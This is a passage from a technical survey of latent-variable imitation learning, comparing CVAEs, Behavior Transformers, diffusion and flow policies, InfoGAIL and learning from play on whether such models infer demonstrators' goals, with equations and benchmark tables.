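A CVAE can collapse because its encoder learns together with the decoder and may learn to output nothing useful. The Behavior Transformer, introduced in *Behavior Transformers* (2022), avoids this by fixing its codes in advance. *From Play to Policy* (2022), which builds on this model, describes the procedure. The k-means algorithm first sorts all recorded actions into $k$ bins of similar actions. A transformer then takes a series of observations and outputs a probability and a small correction for each bin. To act, the policy samples a bin from these probabilities and adds that bin's correction to its center.

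In the corridor, left and right turns would fall into different bins, so the policy would never average them. The bins exist before the transformer starts training, so no penalty can erase the difference. But bins group actions only by similarity, so demonstrators who turn right for different reasons share a bin, while a single demonstrator's actions fall into many bins on the way to one goal.

VQ-BeT, the method introduced in *Behavior Generation with Latent Actions* (2024), replaces the k-means bins, which scale poorly, with a learned dictionary of codes for single actions or chunks of actions. It then trains a transformer to predict the codes from a series of observations and, optionally, a goal.

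Datres and colleagues tested a simpler version that learns the dictionary and the decoder in one stage. It was unstable, and on the four-route task it sometimes collapsed completely. They suggest that training in two stages might help. They set the dictionary size to match the number of modes, a number that is rarely known for real demonstrations.

### Policies without an encoder

Diffusion and flow-matching policies have no encoder. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) applies diffusion to sequences of robot actions. In flow matching, training mixes a demonstrated action with random noise in a random proportion, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action. To generate an action, the policy starts from noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps.

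Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Much Ado About Noising* that the result is a deterministic function of the initial noise and the observation. The noise therefore plays the same role as a code drawn from a prior. No step of training infers a code from an action, so there is no posterior and posterior collapse can't occur.

These policies have a different limit, which is that the network's output changes continuously with the noise. Suppose the noise is a single number, with negative values leading to a left turn (−1) and positive values to a right turn (+1). Somewhere near zero, the output has to pass through the turns in between, so some noise values steer into the wall. The more steeply the output changes there, the fewer such values there are.

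Datres and colleagues turn this into an inequality. Let $N$ be the number of modes that the policy produces with probability above $\tau$, $\Delta$ the smallest distance between modes, and $L$ the most that the action can change per unit of change in the noise. The probability $B$ of an action that belongs to no mode then satisfies

$$B \ge (N-1)\,\frac{\Delta}{2L}\,\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

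where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. With sixteen modes, a threshold of 1% and $L = 2\Delta$, at least 10% of the policy's actions fall between modes. With $L = 20\Delta$, the minimum is 1%. A policy can avoid invalid actions by being steep or by dropping modes, so techniques that keep a network smooth tend to cost it modes. The decoder of a CVAE with a continuous code faces a similar limit.

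### Sixteen routes and sixteen goals

Datres and colleagues compared all these designs on four navigation tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each. The policy received one image at the start and had to output the complete 60-step path. A path succeeded if it hit no obstacle, ended close to a valid endpoint and was not much shorter than the demonstrators' paths. Besides the tasks with two and four routes, there was one with sixteen routes to the same endpoint and one in which the demonstrators headed for sixteen different goals.

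| Policy | Two routes | Four routes | Sixteen routes | Sixteen goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CVAE | 96% | 94% | 47% | 48% |
| Discrete codes | 57% | 67% | 52% | 52% |
| Diffusion | 100% | 89% | 41% | 44% |
| Flow matching | 94% | 91% | 44% | 49% |

Regression averaged the routes and never succeeded. The seven generative policies, three of which are not in the table, succeeded 37% to 52% of the time, averaged over the two sixteen-mode tasks. Yet each covered at least 94% of the modes. A mode counts as covered after a single successful path, so a policy can cover all sixteen modes and still crash more than half of the time.

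The smoothness limit explains some of these crashes. The flow-matching policy's measured steepness, relative to the distance between modes, was about 8 and 18 on the two easier tasks but only 1.7 and 2.6 on the harder ones. On the harder tasks, about half of the noise values sampled on lines between two modes gave invalid paths.

But smoothness can't be the only cause. A policy with discrete codes has no values between codes, and it still failed about half of the time. The CVAE also failed often when the encoder had computed its code from a demonstrated path, which left nothing to choose. Averaged over the four tasks, 65% of its paths were valid with these codes and 61% with codes drawn from the prior, so most of its failures came from executing an option imprecisely rather than from drawing a bad code.

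Success rates were similar for sixteen routes to one place and for sixteen different places. A latent-variable cloner represents routes and destinations in the same way, and nothing in the latent code indicates whether it stands for a goal or a way of reaching one. The tasks were built to be ambiguous, and the same study found little such ambiguity in standard robot benchmarks.

### Drawing an option is not inferring a goal

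Suppose a CVAE has learned perfect codes for the two turns in the corridor. In training, the encoder receives a recorded right turn and infers the code for "right". In use, the policy reaches the end of the corridor and draws one of the two codes at even odds, without inferring a goal.

The same model is no better at predicting a demonstrator, even one who has just leaned right. Averaged over codes, its prediction is

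$$\pi(a \mid s) = \int p(z \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid z, s)\, dz$$

which depends on the state alone, so its lowest possible loss at the turn is still 1 bit.

Even in training, what the encoder infers is not the goal. It gives a right-goer who turns left by mistake the code for "left".

A CVAE can only infer a demonstrator's goal before the turn in its prior. A prior that also received the history, $p(z \mid s, h)$, could use the lean to lower the loss to 0.58 bits. Play-LMP, a method for learning from play data, instead supplies the goal by giving its prior a goal state. In both cases, the evidence about the goal comes from the prior's inputs, not from having a latent variable.

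A low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence about how a policy will behave, because the encoder has already seen the demonstrated actions. Datres and colleagues show this on PushT, a task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target. They trained three versions of one autoencoder that differed in the prior and in how training matched codes to it. With codes from the encoder, all three reconstructed demonstrated action chunks about equally well. With codes from the prior, the version whose prior ignored the observation reached an overlap of 0.0004 between block and target, on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with a learned prior and codes matched to the observation reached 0.75.

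### Keeping to one option

A policy can reproduce the demonstrators' behavior over a whole episode without inferring anything if it draws one of the two goals at the start and uses it for both the lean and the turn. The lean and the turn will then go to the same side 86% of the time, as they do in the recordings. Drawing again at the turn lowers this to 50%.

Often the surroundings keep the option stable, as a side passage would if only demonstrators going left entered it. Datres and colleagues suggest that even small deviations can commit a policy to a branch in this way, and replanning then keeps it on course. The shared corridor doesn't help in this way because demonstrators with different goals all pass through it.

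A chunk of actions keeps an option stable until the chunk ends. ACT's chunks of 100 actions last two seconds at 50 actions per second. Zhao and colleagues found that average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100. They attribute this mainly to smaller accumulated errors, and ACT draws no options that could change. Committing to a chunk for longer also delays corrections. Datres and colleagues trained a flow-matching policy on 30-action chunks in a simulated kitchen. It completed an average of 2.4 out of four subtasks when it replanned after every two actions, but 1.0 when it carried out all 30. Their navigation tasks don't test stability, because a single draw produced the entire path.

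ACT can smooth the robot's movement by computing a new chunk at every step and averaging the overlapping predictions for the current moment. If it drew a new code for each chunk, it would average left turns with right turns, and the robot would again head for the wall.

A policy can also take its own recent past as input, as the Behavior Transformer does with its window of observations. If the window includes the lean, the policy can turn in the same direction. It would then be using its own random lean as if it were evidence of a goal.

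The most direct solution is to hold the code fixed. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) trains a CVAE to produce a representation of a short verbal description, called inner speech, from the last $W$ steps of behavior. A diffusion policy then acts on this representation and the current observation. The system replaces the inner speech only every $W$ steps, so an option can switch only then, and recent behavior influences the next one. But in a corridor that takes longer than $W$ steps to walk, the lean would have dropped out of the window before the turn.

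Keeping the same code for a whole episode helps only if the code describes something that lasts that long. ACT's encoder computes a separate code for each chunk, and Kang found that these codes reflected the motion in the chunk but not the character of the whole demonstration. For a code to represent a destination from the lean to the turn, training has to assign one code to the entire trajectory.

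## What does InfoGAIL recover from unlabeled demonstrations?

InfoGAIL draws one code at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. Training rewards the imitator for behavior from which a classifier can recover the code. Li and colleagues built the method on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains an imitator differently from cloning.

### Generative adversarial imitation

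Behavioral cloning is off-policy, because the imitator learns only from recordings of what demonstrators did. GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), is on-policy. The imitator acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and a second network, the discriminator, receives one state-action pair at a time. Its output, $D(s,a)$, estimates the probability that the pair came from the imitator and not from a demonstrator. The objective is

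$$\min_\pi \Big\{ \max_D \Big( \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E} \log\big[1 - D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi} \log D(s,a) \Big) - \lambda H(\pi) \Big\}$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a bonus for randomness. The discriminator's updates make it better at telling the two sources apart. The policy's updates lower $\log D$, so the imitator earns more for pairs that look like the demonstrators'. No gradient passes through the environment, so the policy has to learn by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as its reward.

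If training fully succeeds, the discriminator can only guess. Apart from the effect of the entropy bonus, the imitator then has the demonstrators' occupancy measure, which is the distribution of state-action pairs that a policy produces as it acts:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

Here $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. An occupancy measure counts state-action pairs but doesn't record which ones came from the same trajectory. An imitator in the corridor that chooses its lean and its turn by separate coin tosses therefore matches the demonstrators' occupancy measure exactly. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they trained GAIL on drivers who passed another car on either the left or the right. The imitator passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. They attribute this to the discriminator, which requires most of the pairs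 to match but not whole trajectories.

Giving the policy a code $c$ as an extra input does not guarantee that the policy will use it. A policy whose actions don't depend on $c$ can still have the right occupancy measure, so the objective does not reward behaving differently under different codes.

### A reward for using the code

InfoGAIL adds that incentive by rewarding mutual information between the code and the trajectory:

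$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) - H(c \mid \tau) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid \tau)]$$

The true posterior $P(c \mid \tau)$ is unknown, so a classifier $Q(c \mid \tau)$ stands in for it. For any classifier,

$$\mathbb{E}[\log P(c \mid \tau)] = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + \mathbb{E}_\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid \tau)\big)$$

KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term leaves a lower bound:

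$$L_I(\pi, Q) = \mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + H(c) \le I(c;\tau)$$

With two equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is 1 bit. If the policy ignores the code, the best classifier gives each code a probability of 0.5 and the bound is zero. If the classifier always gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the bound is 0.85 bits. InfoGAIL adds $-\lambda_1 L_I$ to GAIL's objective, so the policy improves its score by making its codes recognizable.

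Classifying whole trajectories of images would have been too expensive, so Li and colleagues used a classifier of single pairs, $Q(c \mid s, a)$. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw codes from a fixed prior $p(c)$ and run the policy, keeping one code per episode.
2. Update the discriminator on pairs from these episodes and pairs from the demonstrations.
3. Update the classifier to recover the codes from the imitator's pairs.
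4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding pairs that resemble the demonstrators' and reveal the code.

The classifier thus learns only from the imitator's behavior, for which the correct code is known. A variational encoder instead computes its codes from demonstrated actions throughout training. InfoGAIL's classifier can label demonstrations after training, but it applies distinctions it learned from the imitator's behavior.

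Keeping the code fixed doesn't guarantee that the imitator leans and turns to the same side. Suppose one code makes it lean and turn left, and the other makes it lean and turn right. If the two codes swapped turns, leans and turns would each still be split evenly between left and right, and every lean or turn would still reveal the code. Both versions score equally under the objective, although demonstrators in the corridor lean and turn to the same side 86% of the time. The information term is higher for either version than for a faithful copy of the demonstrators, because their occasional mistakes leave some doubt about the code. Only the entropy bonus favors the faithful copy.

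### Circles, lanes and overtaking

In Li and colleagues' first experiment, a policy steered a point moving through a plane at constant speed, using the point's last five positions to set its direction at each step. The demonstrations contained three circle-like paths. With three equally likely codes, InfoGAIL learned to produce one path per code. GAIL also drew circles but did not separate the paths, and behavioral cloning drifted away from them.

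The driving experiments used a racing simulator, with camera images as the main input. In one task, human drivers took a turn in the inside or the outside lane. In the other, they passed a car on the left or the right. Each task had 80 demonstrations of 100 frames, and the imitator had two equally likely codes. Early in training, the imitator did not distinguish the two options and often crashed or left its lane. By the end, each code produced a different option, with a few exceptions.

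To test whether the codes matched the drivers' behavior, Li and colleagues applied the classifier to pairs from the demonstrations. It separated almost all pairs correctly in the lane task. The passing task was harder:

| Method | Pairs assigned to the correct side |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| k-means clustering | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine, trained with labels | 85.8% |
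| Convolutional network, trained with labels | 90.8% |

InfoGAIL came within nine percentage points of the accuracy of a network trained on labels. Li and colleagues also ran the lane policy with an equal mix of the two codes, which training had never used. They took the resulting path as a sign that the method generalizes to some extent, although it was another path around the same bend to the same destination.

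InfoGAIL's best-known driving result comes from tests that used no latent code. The full system drove an average of 1,227 distance units, compared with 1,204 for the human driver, 914 for GAIL and 702 for behavioral cloning. The tests measured the effect of other changes, including a different discriminator loss and an extra reward for driving faster. The training data were 20 demonstrations by someone trying to drive fast without crashing.

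### Recognizing a maneuver

The driving results show that InfoGAIL can separate two ways of driving without labels, but not that it can infer goals. Drivers wanted to get around the bend whether they took the inside or outside lane, and they wanted to get ahead of the other car whether they passed on the left or right. The codes therefore represent ways of doing a task, which fits Li and colleagues' stated interest in skills, habits and strategies.

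Recognizing a maneuver is also easier than predicting it. The classifier's input includes the driver's current action, the car's velocity and the two previous actions. Once a car is moving out to the left, one frame is enough to identify the side. The 81.9% is an average over all frames, so it doesn't show how early the classifier could identify the side the driver would choose. The classifier also can't combine weak evidence across frames, because it receives one pair at a time. At the end of the corridor, it couldn't use the lean unless the state included it.

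Li and colleagues also supplied the number of codes and their frequencies, $p(c)$. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, says that users must specify only the number of modes, but the 2017 method also assumes that $p(c)$ is known. Suppose that 70% of drivers pass on the left and the imitator has two equally likely codes. If each code corresponds to one side, the imitator passes on the left half the time. To match the drivers, it must always pass on the left with one code and do so 40% of the time with the other, which reduces the information the code gives about the passing side from 1 bit to about 0.4.

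### Targets, speeds and styles

Experiments with two other 2017 methods come closer to testing whether the imitator infers a goal. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) derived nearly the same objective and called the code an intention. In their main test, a simulated arm reached for one of several targets. The training data were shuffled state-action pairs, with no record of which pairs came from the same trajectory.

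When the number of codes was set to the number of targets, the arm learned to reach all of them, whether there were two or four, and each code selected one target. GAIL without the information term reached only one target when there were two, and only two when there were four. A continuous code, which doesn't require a preset number, also reached both targets when there were two, but only two when there were four. So the information term can separate real destinations, at least when the number of destinations is known.

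However, it can also separate behavior in ways that have nothing to do with the demonstrators' goals. Hausman and colleagues gave the arm two codes but trained it on demonstrations that all reached a single target in the same way. They used only a subset of the demonstrated pairs to make separation easier. The arm reached the target under both codes, but took a different route for each. The information term rewards any difference that a classifier can detect, so the imitator produced two routes even though the demonstrations didn't contain two goals or two styles.

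*Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) takes the code from the demonstrations instead. A variational encoder turns each complete demonstration into a continuous code, and the discriminator receives this code along with each pair, so each demonstration in effect gets its own reward function. This method doesn't need the number of modes to be set in advance. It also solves the corridor's pairing problem, because the discriminator compares the imitator's turn with the turn in the demonstration that the code came from.

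Wang and colleagues first trained the encoder and a cloned policy on 1,500 reaching movements from 50 policies, each with its own random target. Blending the codes of two movements produced a movement that ended between their endpoints, so the code captured where the arm went. Because the encoder receives the whole movement, it would presumably encode a miss as a reach for wherever the arm ended up rather than for the intended target.

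The second test used a simulated two-legged walker, with demonstrations from 60 policies trained to move at set speeds. The codes formed clear clusters by speed, which was the policies' assigned goal. But nearby codes also tended to share a style of movement, even when the speeds differed. These styles were byproducts of training, so the codes represented both the assigned goal and incidental features of how the policies moved.

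### Why the data don't pick out the goal

This mixing reflects a general limit on learning without labels. Suppose people leave a building by the left or right exit and walk fast or slowly, with all four combinations equally common. A two-valued code could represent the exit, the speed, or a mix of the two, with one value for "left and fast, or right and slow" and the other for the remaining combinations. An imitator could reproduce the whole group's behavior perfectly with any of these codes, and each carries exactly 1 bit of information about the trajectory.

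Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a result of this kind for continuous factors. If several independent factors $\mathbf{z}$ generate the data, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ for which $f(\mathbf{z})$ has the same distribution as $\mathbf{z}$, but each factor in $f(\mathbf{z})$ depends on every factor in $\mathbf{z}$. A model built on these new factors produces exactly the same data. For example, if the factors are destination and speed, both normally distributed and measured on scales that give them equal spread, rotating the axes by 45 degrees produces two new factors that each combine destination and speed.

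More data can't determine which factors are the real ones, so choosing them requires labels or assumptions built into the method. The demonstrated behaviors differ, but the data don't determine which differences reflect different goals. This problem is distinct from the one in inverse reinforcement learning, where two goals lead to identical behavior.

The theorem allows methods to work in practice when their assumptions suit the data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick good models without labels.

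InfoGAIL's assumptions may favor style over goals. Its classifier sees one state-action pair at a time, and the information term averages over all pairs. Walking speed can be inferred from any pair that includes velocity, but the exit can be inferred only from pairs at the lean and the turn. In a long recording, the information term would therefore be much larger for a code that represents speed than for one that represents the exit, even though each code carries 1 bit about the whole trajectory.

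### Adding labels

Later tests found that InfoGAIL separated goals poorly. *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models* (Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that existing latent-variable methods did not imitate individual modes properly, and proposed a method without an encoder. *Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tested a simulated arm that reached for one of six targets but did not receive the target's position as input. The most common target had up to 100 times as many demonstrations as the rarest.

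They scored each method by normalized mutual information, which is 0 if codes and targets are unrelated and 1 if they correspond perfectly. Their own method learns how often each code occurs and uses target labels for 0.5% of the data.

| Method | Labels | Learned code frequencies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | None | No | 0.153 |
| InfoGAIL | None | No | 0.301 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | None | Yes | 0.311 |
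| Ess-InfoGAIL without learned frequencies | 0.5% | No | 0.607 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5% | Yes | 0.662 |

Learning the frequencies without labels barely helped, but a few labels doubled InfoGAIL's score. This is expected from the identifiability result, although the methods also differ in other ways. InfoGAIL scored much higher, 0.742, when the modes were circular paths in a plane, so its original success with circles was a poor guide to its performance with hidden targets.

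### When nobody knows the number of modes

Ess-InfoGAIL still requires the number of modes as an input. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) tests the effect of getting that number wrong, scoring how well each method sorted trajectories from a pushing task with six goals. Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.90 when set to six modes, 0.74 when set to three and 0.62 when set to twelve. Plain k-means with six clusters scored a perfect 1.00, because the six kinds of trajectory were already easy to separate. On a six-target reaching task, where the trajectories were harder to separate, k-means scored 0.43 and Ess-InfoGAIL 0.68, again with the correct number.

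Mone and colleagues' own method, CoMI-IRL, doesn't need the number. It represents each trajectory as a point, with similar movements close together, then clusters the points and learns a reward for each cluster. It scored 1.00 on the pushing task and 0.84 on the reaching task.

On the reaching task, the method found twelve clusters for the six targets. The arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way, and the method split every target into an elbow-up and an elbow-down cluster. By the usual formula, splitting each of six equally common targets exactly in half gives a score of 0.84, so this split can explain the whole gap between the method's score and 1.

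Mone and colleagues count the split as an advantage, since a user can then choose the elbow position. But although the method found every combination of goal and way of reaching it, it had no basis for telling the goal from the way. The true reward depended only on the distance from the fingertip to the target. The rewards learned for single clusters differed from it by 0.71 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, because they also penalized the other elbow position. Combining the rewards for the two elbow positions reduced the difference to 0.54, but this requires knowing which clusters share a target.

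In more recent work, Trivedi and colleagues had a vision-language model describe how each demonstration differed from others, instead of using an information term. On a box-aligning task, a policy guided by these descriptions succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 66% for the same kind of policy without them. Replacing the descriptions with k-means clusters gave the worst results of the alternatives they tried. But a policy given a random vector instead of a description also beat the unguided policy, so higher success alone doesn't show that the descriptions captured the demonstrators' intentions.

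In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) groups demonstrations by the reward that best explains them instead of by similarity of movement. This method predicted students' decisions in a tutoring system better than the imitation and reinforcement learning methods he compared it with. Grouping by reward can in principle put two routes to the same target in one group, but the inferred rewards are still ambiguous.

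All of these groupings assume that a demonstrator has one goal per trajectory. *Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Team Behavior from Heterogeneous Demonstrations* (2025) criticizes GAIL-based latent-variable methods for the same assumption, because it makes them unsuitable for people whose intentions change during a task. Islam's next method cuts each trajectory into segments and lets the reward change between them. It outperformed the single-reward methods he tested on one educational and three clinical datasets.

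## What is inferred from play when nobody recorded the goals?

A method that divides a trajectory by intention has to find when the intention changes. Learning from play instead cuts the recording at arbitrary points and treats the last state of each piece as the goal.

*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach with a simulated robot arm at a desk that had a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons that controlled lights. A person steered the arm by remote control and did whatever they liked. In one stretch, the operator picked up the block, pushed the door with it, dropped it inside the cabinet and finally dropped it off the table. Continuous recordings like this, without task labels or boundaries, are called play data.

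In Lynch and colleagues' account, an operator at play imagines a state to bring about, such as a ball in a cup, chooses one of several ways to get there (placing, tossing or bouncing the ball), and carries it out. Unlike random movement, play therefore has a goal at every moment, but the goal changes often and the log never contains it. Play is also easy to collect and varied. In the same recording time, it covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as demonstrations of 18 set tasks, and 14.4 times as much as random movement.

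### Turning an end state into a goal

Hindsight relabeling comes from reinforcement learning. A robot that misses its target has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up, so training can treat the attempt as a success at reaching that place. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states that the most common version assumes a known function that maps each state to the one goal it achieves.

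Play-GCBC (play-supervised goal-conditioned behavioral cloning), the simpler of Lynch and colleagues' two methods, applies this idea to play. Training draws a random window from the recording, takes its final state as the goal $s_g$, and adjusts a goal-conditioned policy to predict every action in the window:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GCBC}} = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_g)$$

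Here $\kappa$ is the number of steps in the window. Nobody has to label the windows. The actions in each one certainly led from its first state to its last, but the operator may not have wanted to reach that last state.

The last state in a window must usually have been a waypoint toward the operator's goal. The follow-up study *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (Dinyari, Sermanet and Lynch, 2020) used windows of 32 to 64 steps, or about one to two seconds. At those lengths, an hour of play contains about 3.6 million overlapping windows, and training can pair each action with more than 60 different end states. An operator may spend ten seconds moving the block into the cabinet, but the goal assigned to a window from the middle of that movement is a gripper slightly closer to the block.

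In the corridor, the goal of a window that ends before the turn is a spot farther along, which is the same for demonstrators who go left and those who go right. Only windows that extend past the turn include an exit. Short windows therefore make imitation easier partly because they use short-range goals that the recording shows, instead of the long-range goals on which demonstrators differ.

### Recognizing plans and proposing them

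Knowing the end state doesn't always determine the action. If some operators place the ball in the cup and others toss it, a policy that receives only the current state and the goal still has to cover both. Play-LMP (play-supervised latent motor plans), Lynch and colleagues' main method, adds a latent variable $z$, which they call a plan. It is a conditional variational autoencoder with the goal state as an extra input. Each training step runs as follows:

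1. Draw a window $\tau$ from the recording and take its first state $s_c$ and last state $s_g$.
2. Pass the whole window to the plan recognition network, which outputs a bell curve over plans, $q(z \mid \tau)$, and draw a plan from it.
3. Have the policy predict each action from the current state, the goal state and this plan.
4. Pass only the first and last states to the plan proposal network, which outputs its own bell curve, $p(z \mid s_c, s_g)$, and penalize the difference between the two curves.

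The loss adds the action error to the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LMP}} = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_g, z) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,p(z \mid s_c, s_g)\big)$$

A weight $\beta$ below 1 was enough to avoid posterior collapse. The robot doesn't use the recognition network after training. A user supplies a goal state, the proposal network outputs a distribution over plans, and the robot samples one and follows it. It samples a new plan every 32 steps, or about once a second.

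The policy and the proposal network both receive the goal state, so the plan does not have to represent it. The plan can repeat information about the end state without penalty, but this does not help the policy. It lowers the action error only by adding something that the end state does not determine, such as whether the operator placed the ball or tossed it. Relabeling therefore treats the outcome as the goal and leaves the latent variable to encode how the operator reached it, so the model does not have to infer what the operator wanted.

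An operator's intention could still influence the plan if it shows in the movement but not in the outcome. If the operator reaches for the drawer handle and falls short, the recognition network receives the whole reach and may encode it much like a successful one. But the policy's goal for that window is a gripper stopped short of the handle.

### Eighteen tasks at one desk

Lynch and colleagues tested their policies on 18 tasks, such as opening the drawer, pressing the red button and putting the block on a shelf. For each trial, they set the desk to the starting state of a held-out demonstration and gave the policy that demonstration's final state as its goal. In the tests described here, the policies received the exact positions of all objects instead of camera images.

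A single Play-LMP policy averaged 85.5% success across the tasks, while eighteen specialist policies, each cloned from 100 demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. When Lynch and colleagues cut the play data to 30 minutes, the single policy still reached 71.8%, although the specialists' demonstrations totaled 90 minutes. Part of the advantage may come from sharing data across tasks, since each specialist learned from only about five minutes of data, while the play-trained policy learned from everything the operator did. Latent plans also helped, as Play-LMP beat Play-GCBC, which lacks them, by up to 50 percentage points on individual tasks.

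These tests measure how well a policy reaches a goal that someone gives it, not whether it can infer a demonstrator's goal. The tests also used the same room, desk and objects as the play. Lynch and colleagues expect their method to work for pairs of start and goal states close to those in the training data, and leave other rooms to future work.

Their evidence for something like goal discovery is a two-dimensional plot of plans, which they produced by passing 512 random windows of play and a set of labeled demonstrations through the recognition network. Plans for handling the drawer lay together, as did plans for pressing buttons, although training had used no task labels. But the recognition network receives the complete window, including which object moved and where it ended up, so grouping by object would produce the same plot. That grouping would not distinguish an operator who opens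 the drawer to fetch the block from one who just likes opening drawers.

Dinyari and colleagues' experiment suggests that the method doesn't need the operator's goals. They cloned 32 minutes of human play with a policy that had no goal input, ran it for ten hours, and relabeled the resulting data in the usual way. Adding this data raised average success on the 18 tasks from 65.6% to 74.6%. Adding random movements instead lowered success, presumably because they rarely did anything useful with the objects. The clone was a recurrent network, so it may have carried something like a goal from one step to the next. *PlayPolicy* (2026) uses the same approach with a diffusion policy, which learns from goal-free human play and then collects more play on its own.

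### Asking for a task in words

Giving a robot orders as goal states is awkward because the user has to produce an image of the finished job. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) added instructions after the recording. Annotators watched short windows of play and wrote the instruction they would give to get the robot from the first frame to the last. One network encoded goal images and another encoded instructions into a shared space, and a single policy trained on both. Because most of the policy's training came from goal images, less than 1% of the data needed an instruction.

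Annotators were asked what happened between two frames, so a faithful answer describes an outcome. They may still have written what the operator seemed to be trying to do. If so, the labels contain some goal inference by the annotators, not the imitator.

When goals are expressed in language, relabeling itself requires an inference. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a final state can be observed directly, but the instruction that a robot's behavior satisfied cannot. The method has a vision-language model infer what the robot did in each failed attempt and choose an instruction that describes it. The instruction the robot was actually following is already known, and relabeling deliberately replaces it.

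*From Play to Policy* also uses future observations as goals, but with a different policy. Its Conditional Behavior Transformer (C-BeT) is a Behavior Transformer that takes a short sequence of future observations as an additional input. In testing, these observations came from the recordings, and a trial counted as a success if the policy did what they showed.

| Task and highest possible score | Play-LMP | Behavior Transformer without a goal | C-BeT | C-BeT with human labels |
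|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at a fork (1) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| Pushing blocks (1) | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Simulated kitchen (4) | 0.04 | 1.77 | 2.80 | 2.75 |

*From Play to Policy* attributes Play-LMP's low scores to tasks that were too long for its plans, which cover only about 30 steps. Future observations worked as well as human labels, but the test defined success as matching the recorded outcome, which favored future observations. Much of this data was more orderly than play. A program produced the block-pushing demonstrations, and the people in the kitchen recordings performed four of seven set tasks in sequence.

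A test with a real robot came closer to play. Volunteers handled a toy kitchen for about four and a half hours without being told to do any particular task. C-BeT then completed 24 of 50 single tasks, compared with 12 of 50 for the version without a goal. On the stove knobs, however, it succeeded in only 3 of 20 trials, compared with 5 of 20 without a goal. An end state can specify a goal only if the model's representation includes the relevant detail, and the image encoder did not distinguish the positions of the knobs. The policy therefore received much the same input whether or not the goal image showed a turned knob.

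CALVIN, a 2022 benchmark, made learning from play data with instructions a standard test. It has about 24 hours of play at four similar desks, with instructions for roughly 1% of the data. A robot receives chains of five instructions, and a chain ends at the first failure. The score is the average number of instructions completed per chain. In the hardest version, the policy trains at three desks and is tested at the fourth.

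*DreamFormer* (Kotb, Weber and colleagues, 2026) still uses Lynch and colleagues' two-part design, in which a plan recognizer receives the whole segment and a plan proposer learns to match the recognizer's output from the current state and the goal. The goal is either the last state of a segment or an instruction. The system first learns a world model, which predicts how the scene will change after each action. It then trains a policy inside this model to keep the predicted states close to the recorded ones.

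| Method | Trained and tested at one desk | Tested at a new desk |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-conditioned cloning without plans | 1.11 | – |
| Lynch and Sermanet's method | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| HULC (2022), cloning with discrete plans | 2.64 | 0.67 |
| DreamFormer | 2.52 | 1.30 |
| GR-1, pretrained on video | – | 3.06 |
| π0.5 | – | 4.42 |
| FLOWER | – | 4.53 |
| SPELL | – | 4.58 |

The last three scores come from *Long-horizon Compositional Manipulation via Meta-Network Dynamic Adaptation* (2026), which introduces SPELL. The scores show that CALVIN's new-desk test is close to solved, but they are weak evidence about inferring goals from unlabeled play. GR-1 used only the CALVIN data that has instructions, yet it scored more than twice as high as DreamFormer. Kotb and colleagues caution against comparing such methods directly with theirs, because GR-1 also learned from far larger collections of video.

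### Was the end state the goal?

Suppose 90% of attempts aim at place A and 10% at place B. After the last action, 20% of attempts slip and end at the other place.

| | Ends at A | Ends at B |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at A | 72% | 18% |
| Aimed at B | 2% | 8% |

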